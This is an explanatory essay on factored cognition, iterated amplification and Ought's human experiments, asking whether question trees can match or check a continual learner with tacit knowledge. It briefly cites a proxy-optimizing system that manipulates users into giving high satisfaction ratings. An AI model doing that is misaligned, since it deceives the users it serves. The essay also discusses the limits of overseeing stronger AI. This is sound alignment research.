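# Factored Cognition and the Tacit Knowledge of a Single Lifelong Learner

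## How factored cognition works, and the learner that challenges it

Factored cognition is a way of solving a hard problem by splitting it into small questions and giving each to a worker who sees little beyond that question. The workers can be people or AI models. Ought, a research non-profit that tried the method on human workers, describes it in a short primer, *Factored Cognition*, as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks.

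AI safety researchers took up the idea because a person who cannot judge a long and difficult piece of reasoning as a whole may still be able to judge each step. Ought contrasts process-based systems, where people supervise the steps, with outcome-based systems, where they supervise only the final result. If people can see that the steps are sound, perhaps they can trust an answer they could never have found themselves.

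All of this assumes that a worker can learn what it needs to know from a message. But people seem unable to put much of their skill into messages, and a future AI that learned over a long working life might have skill of the same kind. It is unclear whether factored cognition could keep up with such an AI, or even check its work.

### A small question tree

Suppose a health district can afford one new clinic and could build it at Market Square, an old bus depot or a plot on the ring road. A factored version of the decision, with fictional numbers, might look like this.

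| Worker | What the worker sees | What the worker returns |
|---|---|---|
| Root | "Which site should the district choose?", then the answers from Access, Cost and Risk | The bus depot |
| Access | "How many residents can reach each site within 30 minutes without a car?", then the answers from Routes and Population | Market Square 41,000; depot 38,000; ring road 12,000 |
| Routes | "Which neighbourhoods are within 30 minutes of each site by bus or on foot?", with a map and the bus timetable | Three lists of neighbourhoods |
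| Population | "How many people live in the neighbourhoods on each list?", with the census table | 41,000; 38,000; 12,000 |
| Cost | "What would it cost to buy and build on each site?", with land prices and builders' estimates | £9 million; £6 million; £5 million |
| Risk | "Could anything make one of these sites unusable?", with the planning files | The ring road plot floods about once in ten years |

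The Routes worker does not need to know that anybody is planning a clinic, and the Root worker never opens a bus timetable. The Root worker has to make the hard trade-off, deciding whether serving 3,000 more people at Market Square than at the depot is worth an extra £3 million.

A worker's *context* is what it must know beyond the wording of its question, and a *hand-off* is the message that passes context from one worker to the next. The Population worker's context is a census table, so the hand-off is easy.

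A nurse who has worked in the district for twenty years hears that the answer is the depot and says it is the wrong place. Pressed for a reason, she says that people from the eastern estates don't like walking past the depot after dark. That can go into the tree as a new question. But her judgement probably rests on hundreds of home visits, most of which she could not recall, and the reason she gave may not be the one that led her to it. The Access worker counted how many people *can* reach each site, but what matters is how many will come, and nobody in the tree had grounds for noticing the difference.

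Trees like this can go much deeper. The Cost worker could have asked about drainage, and whoever got that question could have asked about rainfall. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher behind much of this work, named the limiting case HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. Because the definition refers to itself, it doesn't always produce an answer. If every copy passes the question on unchanged, the tree goes down forever. HCH does give a definite answer if people always split a question into smaller ones, so that each branch ends at something a person can simply answer. HCH serves as an ideal for real systems to approximate, though nobody proposes to build it, and as a way of asking what small steps could achieve with unlimited labour.

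### Amplification and distillation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way of training a model towards the answers that a very large tree would give, without ever running the tree. Write H for the human and A(n) for the model after n rounds of training. Then:

A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

1. Begin with an untrained model, A(0), whose answers are noise.
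2. Amplify. H receives a question, writes a subquestion, reads the model's answer to it, and does this a fixed number of times before writing a final answer. H and the copies of the model together ought to do somewhat better than the model alone.
3. Distill. Train the model on many pairs of question and final answer, until it gives such answers directly with no subquestions. The result is A(n+1).
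4. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

In the first round the helpers are useless, so the model learns whatever H can answer unaided. In the next round H has helpers roughly as good as H. If H asks k subquestions each time and distillation loses nothing, A(n) represents a tree of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ copies of H. With ten subquestions and four rounds, that is 1,111 copies. Each training example still requires only H's time and ten calls to the model, because distillation has trained a single network to reproduce the earlier tree's answers. If the loop converged with perfect distillation, the model would satisfy A = Amplify(H, A), the equation that defines HCH.

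Because H's time is scarce, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. They used its predictions to generate the training data.

The loop closely resembles AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible moves to find a better one than its network would have picked, and the network then learns to imitate the search. Chess has rules that determine who won, but there is no comparable test for where a clinic should go. Christiano and colleagues give the example of two designs for a city's transit system, whose long-run results would take ten years to observe. Their proposal is meant for tasks like this, and it uses the human's way of splitting and recombining questions in place of a score.

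They tried it on five toy problems. In one, a permutation σ shuffles 64 items, and the model must find where an item x ends up after many shuffles. The question is split using the identity σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). To find the item's place after 16 shuffles, ask where it is after 8, then ask where an item starting from that place would be after another 8. A model that can manage 8 shuffles therefore helps to train one that manages 16. The models learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with models trained on the correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

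This is a good result, but it supports only a narrow claim. A hand-written program did the splitting in H's place, and the paper acknowledges that the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real-world problems. The experiments are also limited as a test of tacit knowledge, because everything a worker could need was in an explicit list of facts, and the program got the right basic fact whenever it requested one. The clinic tree, with its timetable and census table, is somewhat like this, but the nurse's tacit knowledge is not available as a list of facts.

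To explain why the resulting system might be safe, Christiano and colleagues start with what tends to go wrong without amplification. When developers cannot measure the real goal, they train on a proxy, and a system that optimizes hard for the proxy can behave in ways nobody wanted, for instance by manipulating users into giving high satisfaction ratings. Amplification needs no such measure. The standard for a good answer, including value judgements, is implicit in how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies, and the hope is that the model learns this standard along with competence.

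The rest of the safety case is an argument by induction. Suppose A(n) tries to answer as H would wish. Then Amplify(H, A(n)) should do so too, since H makes all the coordinating decisions. If distillation copies that behaviour faithfully, A(n+1) inherits it, and so does each later model. But distillation might not be faithful. The amplified system also has to be better than the model inside it, or repeating the process won't produce better models.

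According to the paper, even a small improvement is enough, and ten copies that together do 10% better than one still provide a useful training signal. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be suited to parallel work, and they avoid the office politics of a real organisation. Only the training data comes from splitting problems into parts. The paper notes that considering a problem whole can be much more efficient than solving its parts separately, and that the trained model may well learn to do so. A defender of amplification can therefore agree that good judgement is holistic, while claiming that a tree can produce answers good enough for a holistic judge to learn from.

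*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a survey in which many of the proposals build on amplification, describes a version where the human and the model's copies also use the tree to oversee the model being trained, at intervals, as its target changes. Decomposition must then produce answers as good as the model's and also let them judge whether the model itself is sound.

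### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in context

A language model stores information in its weights and its context. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in the network. Training stores facts and skills in them, and in the usual design they stay fixed once training ends. The context is the text the model is currently processing. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates a context of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with perfect recall of a 300-page book, and adds that the model has no way to move information from its context into its weights.

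In factored cognition, all copies of A(n) have the same weights, so anything specific to the problem has to reach a worker through the hand-off. Distillation changes the weights, but only by training on answers the tree has already produced.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks a language model's context can substitute for only a little of what its weights do. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) distinguishes information, which is keeping track of what is going on, from knowledge, which includes wholly new ways of conceiving of things. Byrnes imagines a language model trained on data from which all linear algebra has been removed. He predicts that, even with a linear algebra textbook in its context, the model would fail to answer hard questions that go beyond the book.

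A model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes argues that this chain of concepts is too long for a single pass. He thinks taking notes doesn't help, because the model's weights stay the same and it can't follow its notes any better than it followed the textbook. A human student with a textbook and a scratchpad learns the subject in weeks or months because the student's brain changes along the way.

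Among the readers who objected to the essay, one replied that a written note does carry results forward, because the model can put a conclusion into words that its early layers can use at once. The reader added that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could teach the model to write notes that suit it. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. His prediction holds only if no text would be good enough, even text the model had tailored to itself, and a limit on the steps in one pass does not establish that. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memories and summaries will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, but it also reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept working a stored note into conversations where it didn't belong.

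Engineers are meanwhile building ways to move information between the two stores. NVIDIA describes a form of test-time training in which a model keeps adjusting weights as it reads. In tests with 3-billion-parameter models, the researchers saw no limit as contexts grew longer. One of Byrnes's commenters pointed to a February 2026 system from the company Sakana that turns a document directly into a compact set of weight changes. Byrnes does not count this as continual learning, by which he means something that can go from random weights to expertise. Still, it means that a future hand-off might not have to be text. As long as it is text, the argument over the textbook is about how much a hand-off can hold.

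### One agent that never stops learning

The other kind of system is a single agent that works for months or years, with no tree. Its weights keep changing as it works, so its experience accumulates. Such an agent is a *continual learner*.

Byrnes has worked out one case in detail, which he calls *brain-like AGI*, a general AI that learns and plans by the same kind of algorithms as the human brain. The algorithms do not exist yet. In the *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes expects a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, though he says it might take less or more time than that. Brain-like AGI is not a simulation of anyone's brain, and it need not have human drives.

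In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) classes future brain-like AGI as a kind of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, and thinks it would have more in common with the game-playing program MuZero than with a language model. Such an agent has a *world model*, which predicts how its surroundings will behave and what an action would lead to. A learned value function, or critic, scores the plans the agent is considering by how valuable they seem. The programmers write the reward function, which plays the part that pain and hunger play in people.

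Experience reshapes the value function through its errors. In the simplest textbook version, an agent that moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r makes this correction:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the agent's estimate of how good situation s is, α sets how big a correction it makes, and γ (at most 1) discounts what lies further off. The bracket is the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. If a plan turns out better than predicted, the agent raises its estimate for situations like the one it started from. The agent also uses surprises to correct its world model. It can learn this way without putting any lesson into words, and after a million corrections there may be no record of what it learned from which experience.

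Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* uses the same theory to describe the brain, with a learning subsystem that starts out rather like an untrained network and a mostly hard-wired steering subsystem that supplies goals and rewards. How much of the brain learns from scratch is in dispute, and Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker among those who would probably disagree with him. However that dispute is resolved, the problem for factored cognition remains as long as the agent learns much of its skill on the job.

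*Foom & Doom 2* contrasts language models with brain-like AGI by where their competence comes from. In 2025, Byrnes thought language models got nearly all of theirs from imitating human text, though he allowed that heavier use of reinforcement learning could change this. Other models can train on the same text. A brain-like AGI would instead try out ideas, keep the ones that worked and build on them open-endedly, and its weights would change as it went. If one ran the district's health services for ten years, it might well judge the bus depot much as the nurse does, for reasons not recorded in any file.

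### The challenge

The argument against factored cognition has four premises.

1. The learner's skill rests on its own experience. It is good at siting clinics because it has watched what happened to many earlier decisions, its own among them.
2. Much of that knowledge is unstated. Byrnes's comparison is with a charismatic salesperson, who relies on thousands of learned rules of thumb that are hard to describe. Researchers could try to read the rules out of the network, but they would face a giant world model with no labels on its entries, and the entries would keep changing.
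3. The knowledge is *entangled*, so that nobody can take out one part and use it properly without much of the rest. "Avoid the depot" is a poor rule for someone who doesn't know which patients it concerns, or what would make the depot acceptable.
4. Fresh workers lack it. They may be just as clever as the learner, but they have not had its history, and a hand-off gives them only what somebody can state and they can understand on arrival.

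Brain-like AGI depends on experience more or less by design. Fresh workers lack that experience almost by definition, although a copy of the learner would have it. It is less certain how much of the learner's knowledge is unstated and how closely connected that knowledge is. Some unstated knowledge can also be put into words. The nurse gave one reason under light questioning and might give twenty under better questioning. A tree with a large enough budget might not need her knowledge at all, if it could reach the same answer from bus records and patient surveys.

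The conclusion from the four premises is that decomposition can neither match such an agent nor check it, and Byrnes argues something close to this about using weaker AIs as supervisors. To match the agent, a tree of fresh workers would have to make decisions as good as the agent's, but to check it, the tree would only have to tell the agent's good decisions from its bad ones. Checking is sometimes far easier, as when a reader follows a proof they could never have found, so decomposition might be able to check the agent even if it can't match it.

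## What makes a problem divisible, and how much context must be passed

How well a problem divides depends on what a worker has to send back and what the worker has to know before starting. The clinic tree, for example, relies on short replies. The Population worker might spend a whole morning with the census table, but the Access worker has only three numbers to read. If the district had asked somebody to think about clinics for an hour, that person might have learned just as much, but what they learned would have been hard for anyone else to use.

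### Long work, short results

The difference between solving a subproblem and thinking for an hour is hard to define, because anyone who thinks for an hour learns something, and whatever they learn could count as the solution to some small problem. One proposal, from online discussions of factored cognition, is to judge by the length of the result, where the result includes everything about the subproblem that matters for the larger problem. On this view, a good subproblem hides complexity, in that solving it takes a lot of work but the result can be stated in a few words.

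A chess player who studies a position for an hour comes away with several half-formed plans and a feeling that her king is less safe than it looked. She couldn't pass all of that on briefly. But if she asks only whether to move her bishop to a particular square, and finds that the move loses, she can report all that she was trying to find out by saying "don't."

Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program needs 900,000 lines, and a programmer writes 50 working lines an hour. That is 18,000 hours of work, so a hundred programmers working 30 hours a week would finish in six weeks. In practice they would take much longer, because each line gets harder to write as there is more code for it to interact with. But if the program divides into three equal parts with simple interfaces, a team working on one part needs to understand only its own 300,000 lines and a short specification of what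 the other parts expect.

Real problems seldom divide this cleanly, and finding where to divide them is part of the work. One critic of the proposal gave the example of a pizza chain that wants an iPhone app and an Android app. If the Android team sees none of the iPhone team's work, it has to repeat design decisions it could have copied. Someone new to a subject often can't tell where to divide it, and by the time they can, they have already done much of the thinking themselves.

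Another reader had a more abstract objection. Let f be a procedure that turns a short input into a string of a million bits. Suppose the task is to compute f(a) and f(b), then compare them position by position, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The obvious division gives f(a) to one worker, f(b) to another and the comparison to a third. This division fails the length test because both intermediate results are a million bits long, yet it seems sensible because combining the two strings is simple.

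The defence was that the final answer is also a million bits long, so the intermediate results are not long by comparison. Alternatively, one worker could produce the first half of the final string and another the second half, so that each returns only 500,000 bits. But if computing half of f(a) takes as long as computing all of it, this doubles the work, since both workers have to run f on both inputs.

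The objector preferred to judge a division by the total effort it takes, including the time spent writing questions and any work that several workers repeat. This seems the better standard. The length of a result is one factor among several, and it matters most when somebody has to read and understand the result before going on. Judging by total effort also avoids a sharp line between divided and undivided problems. A worker who thinks for an hour and then writes down everything for a successor has divided the problem too, though probably inefficiently.

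The nurse's verdict on the bus depot, "It's the wrong place," is short enough to pass the length test easily. But it depends on twenty years of home visits, none of which appear in it, and no other worker in the tree could have produced it. The length test covers only what a worker returns, and the harder question for factored cognition is what the worker needed to know.

### Watchmakers, safes and rooms

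Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain why so many problems can be divided. Their watches each have about 1,000 parts, and customers often phone them while they work. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he answers the phone.

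Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus needs 1,000 uninterrupted additions in a row, and the probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora needs only ten in a row, which he manages nine times out of ten, though he has to complete 111 units for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself). If p is the chance of an interruption, the average number of additions it takes to get n in a row is:

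[(1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1] / p

For Tempus this comes to about 2.3 million additions per watch. For Hora it is about 10.6 per unit, or 1,170 per watch, so Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated about 4,000 times. His shortcut counts five parts per unit for Hora, the typical loss from an interruption, although Hora usually adds all ten without interruption.

Simon thinks problem-solving works the same way, with recognisable progress as the stable unit. He imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Trying combinations blindly would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, about 500 attempts are enough.

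Separate parts aren't enough to make a problem divisible. Without the clicks, the safe's ten dials are still separate, but nobody can tell when one of them is right. A tree of workers has a similar problem if no one can recognise a good partial answer. When the district chooses a site, it may not find out whether the choice was good until patients have spent a few years turning up or staying away. Simon names previous experience as another way to narrow a search, because people retry the paths that worked before, but a fresh worker lacks the nurse's experience.

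Simon also describes a property he calls *near-decomposability*. His example is a perfectly insulated building divided into rooms by thick walls, with each room divided into cubicles by thin partitions. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days, it is about the same throughout the building.

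If somebody made a table of how easily heat flows between each pair of cubicles, the large numbers would all belong to pairs in the same room. Simon draws two conclusions about systems of this sort:

1. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

Once the temperature in a room has evened out, a single thermometer reading describes the room well enough to predict its effect on the rest of the building. That reading is a short result in the sense of the length test. Near-decomposability therefore helps explain where short results come from, since they are available when a part of the world affects the other parts mainly through a few totals or averages.

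Simon concedes that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. But he argues that such systems are common in nature and society, and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are much rarer. In his account of the economy, most industries have strong ties to only a few others. Household consumption is an exception because it has strong ties to most industries, so Simon has to treat it separately.

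In the clinic decision, land prices and bus timetables have little to do with each other, so separate workers can handle them. Whether patients will come may be more like household consumption, since it could depend on the bus route, the street lighting, the opening hours and who else uses the building, perhaps in combination. A worker who received only the average walking time would be missing most of the relevant information.

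### The price of a note written in advance

In a simple question tree, whoever writes a subquestion has to decide what context to include before the worker starts, when no one yet knows what the worker will need. *Communication complexity*, a branch of theoretical computer science, offers a way to measure how much context must be passed. Researchers in the field count the bits that separated parties have to exchange, but not the computation each party does.

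INDEX is one of the standard problems in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015). Alice holds a string of n bits. Bob holds a number i between 1 and n, and wants to know the bit at position i. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing i.

If Bob must always be right, Alice can do no better than send the whole n-bit string. She might hold any of 2ⁿ strings, but there are fewer than 2ⁿ messages shorter than n bits. If she used only shorter messages, two different strings would share one. Those two strings differ at some position. When Bob asks about that position, he has the same message in both cases, so he gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

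Allowing mistakes helps less than one might expect. Suppose the bits are random and Bob may be wrong with probability e, averaged over positions. Then Alice's message still needs at least this many bits:

n[1 − H(e)], where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e) measures how uncertain an outcome with probability e is. For a million bits and an error rate of one in ten, the bound is about 531,000 bits. *Unit Interval Selection in Random Order Streams* (2026) notes that the requirement is still at least a fixed fraction of n even if Alice and Bob share the same random numbers.

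If Bob speaks first instead, he sends i and Alice replies with the bit. This takes about log₂(n) + 1 bits. With n = 1,000,000, Bob needs 20 bits to name a position, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and Alice needs one bit to reply. This 21-bit exchange replaces a million-bit note, and Bob could ask more than 47,000 separate questions before the conversation used as many bits as the note.

Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) suggests 400 characters as one possible limit on what a worker can read or write. At eight bits per character, that is 3,200 bits, so Alice's string would need 313 such messages, while Bob's question would fit in three characters.

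A one-way hand-off is therefore the worst case, because the sender has to prepare for every question the receiver might have. Asking the person who knows takes far less work. The nurse would need a very long document to record everything about her district that might one day matter to a planner, but she can answer "Would your patients use the depot in the evening?" in a moment. Ought's relay experiment used one-way hand-offs, with each participant leaving notes for a successor and then departing.

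The figure of a million also holds only if the string has no pattern. *Gap-Majority Lemmas in Communication Complexity* (2026) defines a version of INDEX in which Alice's string contains a fixed number k of 1s. If only ten of her million positions hold 1s, she can list them in about 200 bits, and Bob can infer that the rest are 0s. Many ordinary handovers are probably like this. A nurse who covers for a colleague already knows how a clinic runs and needs only the exceptions. So the length of the hand-off depends on how much the receiver could have guessed, and a worker with a good general education needs a shorter note than one without.

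In one design from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker in a question tree can keep a reference to another worker and send that worker follow-up messages. In the example, a worker asks for the size of a football field, learns that an American one covers 4,351 square metres, and then asks about a soccer field instead, a follow-up that makes sense only to someone who has seen the first question.

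When the workers are people, nobody can save a worker's state of mind and return to it later, so Ought proposes to give the follow-up to a different person, who reads the notes the first one left. The new person can answer questions about the notes, but whatever the first person was thinking and didn't write down is lost, so asking the new person is not the same as asking the first.

### When talking does not help

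INDEX requires little communication when Bob can tell Alice exactly what information he is missing. In *set disjointness*, another standard problem, Alice and Bob each hold a list of items from the same catalogue of n items, and they want to know whether any item is on both lists. Here, neither of them can say exactly what information they are missing.

Suppose the nurse has a list of everything that would keep her patients away from a clinic, and a surveyor has a list of everything that is true of the bus depot. The depot is a bad site for the clinic if any item is on both lists. But the nurse doesn't know which facts about the depot to ask for, and the surveyor doesn't know which ones to mention.

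Alice could send Bob her whole list, using one bit for each item in the catalogue, and Bob could reply with the answer. If they must never be wrong, no other exchange can save more than a few bits. The proof uses the cases where Bob's list contains exactly the items missing from Alice's. With n items in the catalogue, there are 2ⁿ such cases, one for each list Alice might hold, and the correct answer in all of them is "no overlap".

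If two of these cases, with different lists for Alice, produced the same conversation word for word, we could swap the two Bobs without changing the conversation. Each party would still see messages that fit its own list, so the conversation would still end with "no overlap". But because Alice's two lists differ, at least one of the swapped pairs has an item on both lists, which makes that answer wrong. Every case therefore needs its own conversation, and 2ⁿ different conversations require at least n bits.

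Even if the parties can make random choices and accept a small chance of error, they must still exchange on the order of n bits. This holds no matter how many messages they send, and even if they know beforehand that the lists share at most one item. *Gap-Majority Lemmas in Communication Complexity* uses that version of the problem and points to proofs from 1992. The bound applies to hard cases, however. If the nurse's list has only ten entries, she can send it in 200 bits.

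Disjointness also bears on the hope that a tree of workers might check an expert it can't match. Suppose the catalogue has a million items and someone claims that the nurse's and the surveyor's lists overlap. They can name the shared item in 20 bits, and the nurse and the surveyor can each confirm that it is on their own list. If the claim is that the lists don't overlap, the same swapping argument shows that even an adviser who had seen both lists could not prove it to them with a message shorter than a million bits. Similarly, a tree might easily confirm a flaw in a decision once somebody has pointed to it, but still have no efficient way to confirm that the decision has no flaws.

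### What the bit count leaves out

All these results assume that the knowledge is already in bits that its owner can read. Alice knows what her string contains, but the nurse may be unable to produce her list, and may recognise an obstacle only when she meets it.

Bob also knows which question to ask. The Access worker in the clinic tree had no reason to ask about walking past the depot after dark, so having the nurse's telephone number would not have helped. Human teams deal with this partly by keeping people in the room. Someone who tried an idea last week can sit silently through most of a meeting and speak up when a colleague suggests it. One sceptic complains that in factored cognition each worker delivers a report and leaves, so the worker isn't there when the report turns out to matter for something nobody had asked about. Keeping the expert present solves this, but then the expert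 has to follow the whole discussion, which makes the tree more like a meeting.

Alice and Bob also agree on what each position in the string stands for, and they don't have to interpret the bits. A sentence such as "the eastern estates are difficult in winter" might tell another nurse a good deal, but an accountant would need more words, or perhaps some weeks in the district, to understand it. Communication complexity doesn't count thinking, so it leaves out the time a receiver needs to understand a message. For people, this is often most of the effort of communicating.

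For these reasons, the bounds are more useful for understanding the structure of a problem than for estimating how much context a real one requires. They do identify two ways a tree can fail for lack of context. In the first, a short question to the right person would have been enough, but the tree's design prevented it. In the second, the relevant facts are split between two people who would have to compare nearly everything they know. Better channels for questions would fix the first problem but do little for the second.

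### Passing on material without reading it

Computer scientists have long used *pointers*, references to pieces of data, to hand over something large without copying it. Ought introduced pointers into its question trees because plain messages fail even at simple tasks. For example, a worker with fifteen minutes can't read a list of a million items, so they can't sort it or pass it to anyone else.

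With pointers, a worker who asks for the product of 300 and 5,019 can replace each number with a reference. The next worker sees only a request to multiply #1 by #2. That worker can open either reference to see the number, or pass it on unopened in another question, such as whether #1 equals 1.

A book can be a chain of such references. The worker summarising it sees the first sentence and a pointer to the rest, opens the pointer, and finds the second sentence and another pointer. In a 2018 talk, Ought gave the example of a question about why a character in a novel crashed a car. The novel is too long to include in the question, so the question includes a reference to it instead. A worker can likewise return a reference to an essay that is too long for a reply.

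In Ought's *Patchwork*, an early program for running such trees, pointers start locked and a worker chooses which to unlock. A worker can ask a question, include the locked pointer to its answer in a second question, and include the pointer to that answer in a third, all without waiting for any answers. The worker has to wait only when unlocking the last answer.

Pointers greatly weaken the objection about two long strings. The worker at the top receives references to f(a) and f(b) and can pass them on without reading either string. The worker who receives them for comparison can then delegate the comparison in small pieces. The full strings don't have to be passed up and down the tree, even though they are still long.

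A pointer also reduces how much information a hand-off must carry. Whoever writes the question doesn't have to guess which part of a file the worker will need, because the worker can decide later and look up only that part, as Bob does when he speaks first. For a file of a million bits, the worker sends 20 bits to specify a location and gets one bit back.

Even set disjointness becomes manageable if both lists are in files that every worker can open. If the catalogue is divided into a thousand blocks of a thousand items, each worker can read the same block of both lists, 2,000 bits in total, and report whether it found an overlap. Other workers then combine the reports in small groups. Together the workers still read two million bits, but no individual reads much, and every reply is a single bit. Disjointness is very easy to divide. It took a lot of communication before because the two lists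 were in different people's heads, so one person had to convey their list to the other.

In principle, pointers and subquestions are enough to run any computer program. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested this with a minimal programming language called the lambda calculus. After a person had worked through two small expressions step by step, the system could evaluate every other expression by reusing the recorded steps. Ought concludes that if a tree can't solve a problem, it will be because its workers couldn't come up with the right program through a series of short tasks. This is a real limit, since devising the program may be the part that requires experience.

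A worker with pointers still has to work out where to look. Ought worries that every worker might act sensibly on what they can see while the whole tree goes wrong, because nobody sees the big picture. It suggests a command that returns a pointer to the entire tree of questions and answers, so that new workers can examine it. But it adds that reasoning about such a large object in small pieces may be hard for the same reasons the original problem was. If the Access worker's mistake was to count who can reach a clinic instead of who will come, a reviewer could open every file in the tree, find that the sums were correct, and miss the mistake.

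The material also has to exist before anyone can point to it. According to Ought, an especially hard case is any problem for which people would normally learn new concepts over a long period, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. As with Byrnes's linear algebra textbook, pointing workers to every page doesn't give them the habits of thought that a student picks up from the easier exercises. The best suggestion in the talk was to translate the relevant parts of the book into large structures of linked statements that workers could query piece by piece, but the speaker said it wasn't entirely clear how to do this.

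## What Ought's experiments showed about passing context

Between 2018 and early 2020, Ought tested factored cognition with people, who worked in question trees or chains on reading questions, programming puzzles and arguments about reviews. None of these tasks required anything like the nurse's twenty years of experience in her district. The workers mostly had to pass on what they had learned in ninety seconds or ten minutes, and they found even that difficult.

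### Reading questions in Mosaic

*Mosaic* was Ought's web app for building question trees. By July 2018, Ought had used it only in informal trials where one person both split the questions and answered them. These trials were a poor test of passing context, because someone who writes a subquestion and then answers it already knows what the answer is for.

Late in the year, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI) and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. A participant saw one small question at a time, along with any answers that had come back, and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or split it further.

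A person working alone needs 5 to 10 minutes for one of these SAT questions. Groups that split up the work needed at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. They finished only a few of the questions they tried, because each session stopped after an hour. Ought thought they could have solved many, perhaps all, of the rest with more time.

Some of the delay came from the rules. The 90-second limit made people split their questions, but it also made them frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how many characters a worker could read and write. Ought also introduced *oracles*, participants with full background information and no time limit. Oracles answered any subquestion that a tree could obviously handle, which left the other participants to work on those that a tree might not be able to handle.

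Participants also had to agree on habits, such as whether to use all of a subquestion's time budget or give some back when they couldn't use it well. A newcomer doesn't know what colleagues expect and can't learn this from the wording of a question. Ought decided it wanted a fairly permanent group who could get better at splitting questions together. Relying on such a group already departs from the idea of a worker who needs little beyond the question.

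Ought concluded cautiously that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." It was confident that the participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably, but suspected that it hadn't yet reached the hard part. That suspicion seems fair, because an SAT passage is short and contains nearly everything a reader needs, so the only problem is getting the right piece of it to the right person.

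### The programming relay

Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Christiano on the amplification paper, suggested a relay in which a programming problem passes along a chain of people rather than through a tree. Ought tried this from September to November 2018. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) is the fullest account.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes to use however they liked, with a shared document for notes and a code editor. After the first player's turn, a second player who had seen none of the work took over the document and the code, and so on until somebody computed an answer that the website accepted.

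The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players, working alone, would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

Solving only four of forty problems is not a clear failure, because the 48 hours of work averaged just 72 minutes per problem, about what one person might have needed. Fifteen of the chains had five players or fewer, so those problems got 50 minutes at most. The total time works out to 12 hours per solution, or 8 to 36 times the solo estimate, but this overstates the slowdown because it includes the time players spent on unsolved problems. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work, and conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on problems of this kind.

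The players' experiences are more useful than the success rate. One player, commenting on the write-up, described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the player the full ten minutes. But on a problem about prime numbers, the notes made it clear that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, and remembered making the most progress on tasks like this.

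Some simple arithmetic shows why catching up matters so much. Suppose a turn lasts t minutes and a new player needs c of them to catch up. Then the chain takes

t / (t − c)

times as long as it would if nobody had to catch up. With ten-minute turns, five minutes of reading doubles the total time, and nine minutes makes it ten times as long. If the notes take ten minutes to read, the chain never finishes, however good the players are. And notes tend to get longer as a chain goes on, unless somebody gives up a turn to shorten them.

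The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. Their program had to keep track of which digits a number contained, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. That line was still there when the last player finished. Spotting it required understanding both the mathematics and the code, and the ten minutes each player had wasn't long enough.

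Other chains went better. On Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer in three attempts. On A Scoop of Blancmange, players had an answer after 13 attempts that was off by only a hundred-millionth, though the website still counted it as wrong. Players also began marking their notes with brackets and crossings-out to show later players what to skip.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, heard a bleaker account from a participant, in which the shared document was mostly useless. People spent their turns catching up, summarising and repeating work that others had done. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth retold this in 2022 and wasn't sure of the details (he thought the turns lasted five minutes). The account doesn't fit what happened on Prize Strings, but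 if it is right about any of the other three solved problems, the notes contributed even less than the success rate suggests.

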